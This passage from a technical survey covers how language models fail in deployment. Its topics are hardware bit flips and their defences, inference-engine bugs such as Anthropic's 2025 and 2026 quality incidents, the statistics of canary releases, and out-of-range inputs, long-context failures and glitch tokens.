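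The results at the lowest rates need some caution. At a rate of 10⁻¹², a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has on average only 0.13 flipped bits, so most runs would contain no flip. Models also make reasoning mistakes on healthy hardware, and these probably explain some of the faulty logic at that rate. The low rates still matter most in practice, since Wen and colleagues put the usual range for error-corrected data-centre memory at 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹.

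Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers to maths problems after a single fault. In one, a plus sign in the second step had become a minus, and the rest of the working followed from that mistake. Subtly wrong answers like this outnumbered garbled ones in most of their tests, but the count may include problems the model would have got wrong anyway, because they compared the answers with the correct solutions rather than with a fault-free run. Garbled answers are easier to attribute to the fault. They appeared in 13.28% of outputs after weight faults and about 1% after computation faults, and none came from flips in the mantissa alone.

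### When the model acts

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, so it may later correct a wrong output or build on it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared 6,814 runs, more than 2,400 without faults and more than 4,300 with two bits flipped in one randomly chosen weight. They flipped two bits because the error-correcting code in modern GPUs can repair a single flipped bit. The faulty weight stayed in place for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

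Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4% accuracy on HomeBench, a test of smart-home commands. Across the three benchmarks, the faults increased the model's output by 38.0%. Most runs grew much less, and 96% of the extra tokens came from runs with what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. An operator who pays by the token would notice these storms on the bill, but a simple check for repetition could stop them sooner.

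Agents could recover only on AgentDojo, a benchmark with several turns per task. They never recovered from a token storm, because it contained no action, so the benchmark ended the run. After a malformed tool call, the two Qwen models still completed the task about a quarter of the time, and IBM's Granite4.1-30B did so 3.3% of the time. Some agents tried again after detecting that nothing had changed, and others corrected their call after checking it against the tool's specification.

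Other faults produced fluent, correctly formatted actions that were wrong, which no format check would catch. Rubey and colleagues give the examples of a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a problem escalated to the wrong recipient. The faults also changed some agents' security- and alignment-related behaviour, in ways that varied with the model and the scenario.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed fell from 56.0% to 52.3% for Qwen3.6-27B but rose from 51.0% to 57.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. A random fault is unlikely to have improved the model. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

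### Are language models more fragile than image models?

Ko and colleagues conclude that language models can be much more fragile than image classifiers. They flipped random bits in weights and activations, running 100 trials at each bit error rate. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, kept its accuracy up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but by 10⁻⁷ its accuracy had collapsed in most trials. Llama-3.1-8B was already losing accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰, and by 10⁻⁹ it did no better than chance in any trial. The gap in error rate between the two models is roughly a factor of 100 to 1,000.

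But the same bit-flip rate causes more faults in a larger model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion 16-bit weights, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ flips about 128 weight bits. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so the same rate flips about 0.4 bits on average. The language model is about 300 times larger, which roughly matches the gap in fragility. Most ResNet-50 trials collapsed at a rate of 10⁻⁷, which flips only about 41 of the model's weight bits.

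This count leaves out the activations, which received most of the flips. In a trial of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Ko and colleagues count about 156 billion activations and about a billion weights. They also ran trials in which only the top exponent bit could flip. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, there were about 1.5 flips per trial, and the model's accuracy fell to nearly random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. At 10⁻¹², there were 0.15 flips per trial, and accuracy fell that far in 1 of 100 trials. At both rates, about one flip in 15 ruined the model's accuracy.

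Experiments with exactly one fault per run avoid the problem of size. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between size and robustness in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) found that a single flip in a computed value made six image classifiers mislabel an image 14.92% of the time on average. Randomly placed flips in LLMFI's tests lowered language models' scores by about 5 percentage points at most, averaged over the three models, but the comparison is biased against the image models because they used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, in which many of the upper bits can cause a large error.

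There is no good evidence that one flip does more harm to a language model than to an image model. An operator who runs both on the same hardware should still expect the language model to fail at a lower bit error rate, because it has far more bits that can flip.

### Clipping activations

Since the worst errors are extreme values, a cheap defence is to limit how large an activation can get. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman call their version Ranger. It first runs the healthy model on a sample of the training data, 20% in their tests, and records the lowest and highest output, a and b, of each activation function (the step in a layer that decides how strongly each unit responds). In use, it replaces each output y with

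y′ = min(max(y, a), b)

A value inside the interval stays as it is, and a value outside moves to the nearest end.

Ranger applies the same limits to some of the operations that follow, such as pooling, which combines neighbouring values. In one example, an activation function has an upper limit of 10, and the pooling step after it should output 2. A fault changes the 2 to 1,026. If the next limit in the network is 1,000, it reduces the value only to 1,000. But pooling can't produce a value larger than its largest input, so the limit of 10 is valid there too, and Ranger reduces the 1,026 to 10. The value is still wrong, but it is much less likely to change the model's final output.

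In the six classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong label from 14.92% to 0.44%. It increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% and did not lower accuracy on healthy hardware. In one driving example, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, but with Ranger the angle was 156.91°.

These figures exclude faults in the last layer, where clipping does not help because the values directly determine the answer. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman suggest computing that layer twice, which takes little extra computation in an image classifier. The omission matters more for language models, because Chai and colleagues found that the output layer was the most vulnerable part. Ranger's tests also covered only image-based models, and only faults in arithmetic, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory.

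### Coding the range of a stored number

That assumption is weaker for the stacked memory chips in AI hardware. GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. A common code uses them to repair one flipped bit and detect two, but according to Ko and colleagues a single defective circuit can corrupt up to 32 bits at once. Their proposal, RangeGuard, uses the same 16 check bits to protect only the approximate size of each number. For bfloat16 it can work like this:

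1. When the memory controller writes a block, it gives each number a two-bit label for its size, such as below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, or 8 and above.
2. It computes the 16 check bits from the labels and stores them with the data. It does not store the labels.
3. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again from the data and compares them with the check bits. The code can correct the labels in any two 32-bit sections of the block, even if every bit of data in those sections is wrong.
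4. Where a label has changed, the controller replaces the number with a standard value for the correct range: 0.5, 2, 4 or 8.

If a flipped bit has turned 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, its label has moved from the lowest range to the highest. The code restores the lowest label, and the controller returns 0.5. A weight of 0.01 would also come back as 0.5, which is inaccurate but far closer to the original than the 3.4 × 10³⁶ produced by the same flip.

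With this protection, ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷. Without it, under the same mixture of small and large faults, their accuracy dropped sharply at around 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ respectively. In a simulated GPU, RangeGuard slowed programs by 0.008% on average. It would have to be built into new memory controllers, and it can't correct a wrong result from a multiplier, because the controller computes the labels from whatever number it receives. Ko and colleagues keep a conventional code available for data that must be exact.

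### Errors that stay in range

Clipping and RangeGuard both miss an error that leaves a number within its allowed range, such as 0.5 becoming 0.75. Such errors are usually harmless, so both methods can check only the range, which takes little compute. But they also miss most corrupted values that become zero, because zero is within the normal range of almost any activation. About half the corrupted values in the GPU simulations of Tung and colleagues were zeros. Both methods also miss a correct value written to the wrong address.

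Small errors can matter when a later step magnifies them. Ranger reduced the rate of harmful faults in Nvidia's Dave steering model only from 20.42% to 7.35%. The model's last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small change in its input into a large change in the steering angle. Retraining the model to output degrees made it more robust. Narrower limits would catch more errors but also clip more correct values. The same trade-off applies to range checks on a model's inputs.

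### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can detect an in-range error because it compares the result with a second calculation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* uses column sums instead of the row sums that AEGIS uses in training. If a layer multiplies activations A by weights W to give Y, and **1** is a column of ones, then

To reduce overhead, the paper applies the check only to layers whose output is no wider than their input. Narrowing layers were the most vulnerable in LLMFI's tests, perhaps because they concentrate an error in fewer numbers. The checked layers account for about 31% of the matrix multiplication, and protecting them prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults. Memory access often limits serving speed, however, so the saving in time could be smaller than the saving in arithmetic.

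A checksum can also miss a corrupted weight. Take the earlier example, in which A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the weights have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). If the 5 has become 9 in memory, the product has row sums of 45 and 105. The row sums of the weights are now 15 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 45 and 105, because both calculations used the bad weight. To catch the error, the software can sum each row of weights once, when the model loads, and keep the results. Multiplying A by the stored sums of 11 and 15 gives 41 and 93, which don't match the product's row sums, so the software can detect the fault. It then has to reload the weights, because repeating the multiplication would use the same bad weight.

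### Generating the first token twice

The last defence checks the first token of the answer, because that token is exposed to faults. After the model produces it, the software runs the model again on the last token of the prompt, using the cache for everything before it. The model continues with the answer if the two first tokens match; otherwise, the software discards the work and starts again.

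In the tests with LLMFI, this caught 82.20% of the computation faults that lowered accuracy, and users waited 3.37% longer for the first token. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache during prefill. Both attempts read the same cache, so they could produce the same wrong token. A flipped weight would cause the same problem, since the model uses it both times.

The method works only if a fault-free model always picks the same token for the same prompt. Systems that choose tokens at random would need to make the same random choices in both attempts, and even then rounding differences could cause false alarms. The method also does little for long answers, which often begin with a routine word. A fault may leave that word unchanged and still corrupt a number several sentences later.

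## Bugs in the software that runs a model

The same weights on healthy chips can still give different answers, because the software that runs the model also affects the output. A router chooses a server for each request, a compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, and sampling code picks the tokens. Bugs in this software are common. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces 929 bugs from five serving programs to 28 kinds of cause.

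Rounding alone, with no mistake in the program's logic, caused 19.4% of the silent bugs that Gu and colleagues studied. It also makes the other bugs harder to find, because a changed answer doesn't always mean something has broken.

### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, the problem that ByteDance had to solve for its replays. This is called non-associativity, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, a gap of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of the gap, so adding 1 gives about 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half of the gap and the result rounds back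 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give about 1.0043.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the GPU's parallel threads, whose timing can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this. When a language model processes the same batch of requests twice, its GPU code normally adds the numbers in the same order. The order depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core of the GPU can add up a whole row of numbers. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial sums. Batches grow when a server is busy, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

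The 80 different answers mentioned earlier come from a test in which Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With GPU code that keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This code is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

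### When rounding changes the answer

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bfloat16 and float16, always choosing the most likely token. Depending on the model and the task, 49–100% of prompts produced different text. In one test, the small model TinyLlama gave different answers to 59 of 100 maths problems. At the first token that differed, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases they were exactly tied. Where the answers agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. Rounding errors occurred in both groups but changed the choice only where two tokens were almost equally likely, and from then on the model was continuing a different text.

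Many of these differences are harmless. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the pairs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test result. The differences mattered more on school maths problems, where 19% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (about three problems) in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points.

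More precision does not always make a model's answers more consistent. Du and colleagues recomputed the model's last layer in 32 bits whenever the top two logits were very close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22–36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. When they extended the 32-bit calculation to more layers, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. The benefit also disappeared in batches of eight or more requests, so the method is less useful on a busy server.

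### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different models. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimised code.

The first bug, in routing, began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the long-context servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go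 to the same server, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers and a speed optimisation started giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer could contain a Thai greeting, and a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

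### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third bug was in the sampling code. Before Claude picks a token at random, this code discards the unlikely ones. It keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Sorting all the probabilities is complicated because they are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster operation, approximate top-k, which finds the k most likely tokens but may make mistakes among the least likely of them.

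In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time, so two steps that should have found the same highest probability were comparing different numbers.

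As a simplified example of how rounding can remove a token, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.501. Bfloat16 has no value between 0.5 and about 0.5039, so it stores the probability as 0.5. One step computes the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.501. The next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least that maximum, so it discards the most likely token. A probability of 0.503 would have rounded up to 0.5039 and the token would have survived, so a bug of this kind appears only occasionally.

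The engineers added a workaround for temperature zero. On 26 August 2025, they deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations and could drop the most likely token.

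This bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was much faster than it had once been.

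### Why benchmarks and canary releases missed the bugs

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tries changes on a small group first, but it gives several reasons why this was not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly change, and the evaluations were already noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server also can't reveal a routing error. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

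The trial on a small group is called a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before deciding whether to continue. They compare the part of the service that has the change, called the canary, with a control that still runs the old version. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Google recommends response codes and response time as the best measures for its example, a simple web service, but neither shows whether a language model has returned a fluent wrong answer.

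The canary also has to be large enough. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, the chance that at least one of 500 canary requests meets it is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 500 requests would meet the fault, but engineers would still have to recognise them. If 5% of answers are bad anyway and the fault spoils half of the answers it affects, the rate of bad answers rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, or from 25 to 27 in 500. The count varies by about five between samples through chance alone, so engineers could not distinguish two extra bad answers from normal variation.

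The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of requests needed in each arm, the canary and the control:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5.0% and 5.4%, n is about 48,000 requests per arm. A popular service receives that many requests quickly, but a person or program has to grade the 96,000 answers from the two arms. With only 500 requests per arm, the rate of bad answers would have to rise from 5.0% to about 9.6% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this minimum detectable effect in advance to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

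Sticky routing makes the canary even less likely to detect the fault, because requests from the same user are not independent. In the extreme case, 25 users send 20 requests each and all of a user's requests go to the same kind of server. The chance that at least one request encounters the fault is 1 − 0.992²⁵, or about 18%.

A sound canary check can also miss a problem that grows after the check is run. The routing error affected few requests until an unrelated change increased the number.

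### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in March and April 2026. This time, the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. The causes were three changes to the products built on top of them:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints.
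- On 26 March, it shipped a change that should have deleted old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after a wider set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one test.

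Only the second change was a coding mistake. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, and the company accepted this in return for speed, so better tests would not have prevented that decision.

The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will test it for longer and release it gradually.

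In both years, the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together the changes looked like a general decline.

### More sensitive equivalence tests

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. Giving both versions the same questions can make such a test more sensitive. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) count only the questions that one version answered correctly and the other did not. If the old and new versions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least 60 of 100 such questions would then favour the old version is about 3%.

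The test has to allow for rounding. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The test raised no false alarms in these cases. It did flag a version of Llama-3.1-8B that stored its cache in 8 bits and scored 0.79 percentage points lower. The smallest drop it flagged was 0.11 points, in a version of the same model with 8-bit weights. That result is less secure because Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of three related tests is significant at the 5% level, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

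Running the same questions through both versions reduces the number of answers needed. If 2.8% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5.0% to 5.4% takes about 14,000 questions, instead of 48,000 different requests for each version. An ordinary canary release sends each request to only one version, so engineers would have to replay requests or use a fixed set of questions.

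A direct check can find some bugs without statistics. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could check that approximate top-k always returns the most likely token. That would be much less work than grading thousands of answers, but it might still have missed this bug, which depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations.

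Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, compares the numbers inside the model. It runs the suspect software and a trusted reference on the same prompt, and calculates for each component

R = ‖suspect − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

Here "exact" is the reference's output in 32-bit arithmetic, and the other two outputs are computed at the lower precision used in normal service. If R is close to 1, the suspect software is about as inaccurate as rounding alone would make it. The first component where R rises and stays high is the likely location of the bug. Ekka found the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of real cases, at about $30 per case. It covers the model's definition and the GPU code, so it would not find a routing error.

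### Continuous checks, user reports and rollback

Outsiders can also monitor a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities for the first token of each reply, tested whether the averages had shifted by more than their usual fluctuation, and found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service for a year costs about $0.14.

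The method can't distinguish a bug from a deliberate update. Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return the probabilities it needs. It could also miss faults like Anthropic's. At 24 requests a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would appear about once every five days, and the recorded probabilities may not reflect a later mistake by the sampling code.

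User reports helped Anthropic find the bugs in both years. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the routing bug and the top-k bug. Such reports are more useful when engineers can link them to a machine. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex describe a feedback command that let them trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had processed it. The team found a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines that gave slightly worse results. Such tests might also point to defective chips.

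A rollback, which restores an earlier version, can end the harm before anyone understands the cause, as it may have done for Sonnet 4. Servers can do something similar by keeping their last-known-good configuration. But engineers have to know which change to undo. Reversing the load-balancing change of 29 August would have reduced the number of misrouted requests but left the 5 August error in place. The earlier version may also have faults, and a rollback doesn't correct the wrong answers that people have already used. Anthropic's six problems lasted between 4 and 34 days before the company fixed or reversed them.

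## Inputs outside the range a model was built for

Working chips and correct software don't protect a model from bad inputs. Its arithmetic works for almost any number, so the model usually returns an answer even when a value lies far outside the range of its training data.

### How such inputs arise

Many out-of-range inputs start with a change in the systems that supply the data. If a supplier starts reporting prices in cents instead of dollars, every value becomes 100 times larger. An old database may store a missing temperature as −999, and a program not written to handle this convention will treat it as a real temperature. A form can lose a field, or a query can return the same field twice, which changes the list of numbers that reaches the model. New categories can also appear after training. For example, a model may represent the payment method as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking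 the method used. A new method has no place in the row, so the software may send all zeros, a pattern that never occurred in training.

A saturated sensor keeps giving an in-range reading after the real quantity has left the range. A thermometer that can measure up to 120 °C will read 120 in a fire. A single reading of 120 may be genuine, but an hour of readings at exactly the limit suggests saturation.

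Inputs can also be missing text. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) describes sending Claude Opus 5 a prompt that referred to text below but included none. The model invented a text and, in later answers, wrongly attributed it to the user. A company's prompt template could cause the same error if its document field were empty.

### A house price in the wrong units

Suppose a model has learned the following formula from houses of 50 to 200 m²:

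price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area

A decision tree trained on the same houses instead sorts each house into a group using yes/no questions, such as whether the area is above 180 m², and returns the average price of the training houses in that group. The table compares the two models for a 100 m² house when they receive the area in the correct unit, in square feet, or as a placeholder.

| Area received | Formula | Decision tree |
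|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350,000 | about 350,000 |
| 1,076 (square feet) | 3,278,000 | about 650,000 |
| −999 (placeholder) | −2,947,000 | about 200,000 |

The tree puts 1,076 in the group with the largest houses, so it returns roughly the highest price in its training data. An average of training prices always falls between the lowest and highest of them, which limits the error. But this limit also makes the error harder to notice, because 650,000 is an ordinary price, whereas a negative price is obviously wrong. The tree would also undervalue a genuine house of 400 m², which the formula prices, perhaps correctly, at 1,250,000.

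### Straight lines beyond the data

Neural networks usually behave more like the formula than the tree. Many use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. The output changes linearly with the input as long as no unit switches, and the units stop switching far enough from the origin in any one direction.

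In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. They proved that along any direction from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. Their experiments with finite networks of different depths and widths showed the same pattern. Almost immediately outside the training range, a straight line fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

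A network that has learned a curve accurately within its training range will continue it as a straight line outside that range. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions extrapolated badly. Networks trained on linear functions did well if the training data covered every direction from the origin, but errors were much larger if some input variables were always positive or one of them never varied. Real data often have such gaps, as in the researchers' example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

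Changing the activation function doesn't solve the problem. Networks using tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function. To choose the right function, an engineer would have to know the shape of the true relationship outside the training data.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Ideally, a classifier would become less confident as inputs became less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks do the opposite. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the network eventually reaches a region where no more units switch. From then on, the logit for class k is

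f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants. The gap between the highest logit and the others grows with α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Take two classes with equal constants a_k and a gap of 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%. Ten times further out, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%.

This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical v_k, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent it, because dividing all the logits by a fixed number still lets the gap grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help, because these predictions have high confidence. Any detector of unfamiliar inputs has to use something other than the softmax output of such a network.

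The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as incomes or laboratory results in a table. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly cover images, although networks can be overconfident on those too. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by also training on images of noise, with an equal probability for every class as the correct output. The proof also does not cover networks that rescale their activations for each input, as most language models do.

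### Prompts longer than the training context

The inputs of a language model are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so no single token can be too large. But the prompt can be too long. Most current models encode the position of each token with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, examine in detail. RoPE groups the d numbers that attention uses to compare tokens into pairs. For the token at position m, it rotates pair j by the angle

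m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

The first pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per token, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. If d is 128 and the training texts have 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a full turn in training. The slowest reaches only 27°, but at position 16,384 it reaches 108°, four times its largest angle in training.

Lévy and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 4,096-token texts and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was about 17 within the training length but rose above 450 between positions 8,000 and 16,000, even in a version of RoPE with slower rotations, a common adjustment for long texts. Two alternatives kept it near 19. One removes the rotation from the slowly rotating pairs, and the other replaces the position in those pairs with a learned number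 within a fixed range.

The loss of ability can be sudden. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens could retrieve an item hidden in a longer text. A standard RoPE model succeeded in 100% of tests at 8,000 tokens and 0% at 16,000. When its angles were rescaled with a method called YaRN, without retraining, it succeeded in 99% of tests at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000.

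A model can still fail on long inputs when all the rotation angles are familiar, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among all the tokens. Suppose the logit of the relevant token is 10 higher than that of every other token. The relevant token receives 73% of the weight when there are 8,000 others, but only 15% when there are 128,000. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a model without the slow rotations, but with ordinary attention to every token, also fell to 0% at 128,000 tokens. Another design, HiLS, has each token attend to a fixed number of selected text blocks. With the slow rotations removed, it still retrieved 99% of single items at 512,000 tokens, but scored only 52% when it had to follow a chain of variables.

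Commercial models train on much longer texts, and their software often enforces a limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models stop and report the reason if they reach the limit while generating, and older ones return an error if the prompt and the maximum answer length together exceed it. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that drops the least relevant documents until the rest fit. The technology blog Autodidacts reports that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shortens over-long prompts without warning. This may cause a silent failure, such as a confident summary that covers only part of a contract.

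Accuracy also declines well before the limit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and finds a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Models also invented more answers about things not in the documents, with the rate for Llama 3.3 70B rising from 42% to 54%. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models at up to 512,000 tokens and found significant declines in their ability to learn patterns and track a changing state. Some of these models had scored similarly on simple recall tests, so a good recall score is weak evidence that a model can handle a long task.

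*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Most models' scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens, after which some kept falling gradually and others dropped sharply. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 to 7.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 12 points. Some of these sharp drops may occur because the input exceeds the model's limit, which Anthropic gives as 200,000 tokens for Claude models of that generation.

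### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training, often using a collection of text different from the training text. A string that was common in that collection may get its own token but rarely appear in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes so-called glitch tokens to this mismatch, because a token that appears only a few times in training does not get a stable row in the embedding table.

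*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched for such tokens automatically, partly by testing whether models could repeat them. The problem persisted in later models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", replied with the Malayalam word for "people". The model may have learned roughly what the token meant but not how to write it. Finke also found about 936 tokens in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss that had probably never occurred in its training. Nearly all were reserved markers and single bytes, which ordinary prompts rarely contain as separate tokens.

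*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one test. These figures overstate the share of under-trained tokens, because a model receives each token as a single number and may be unable to spell a word that it otherwise handles well. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test.

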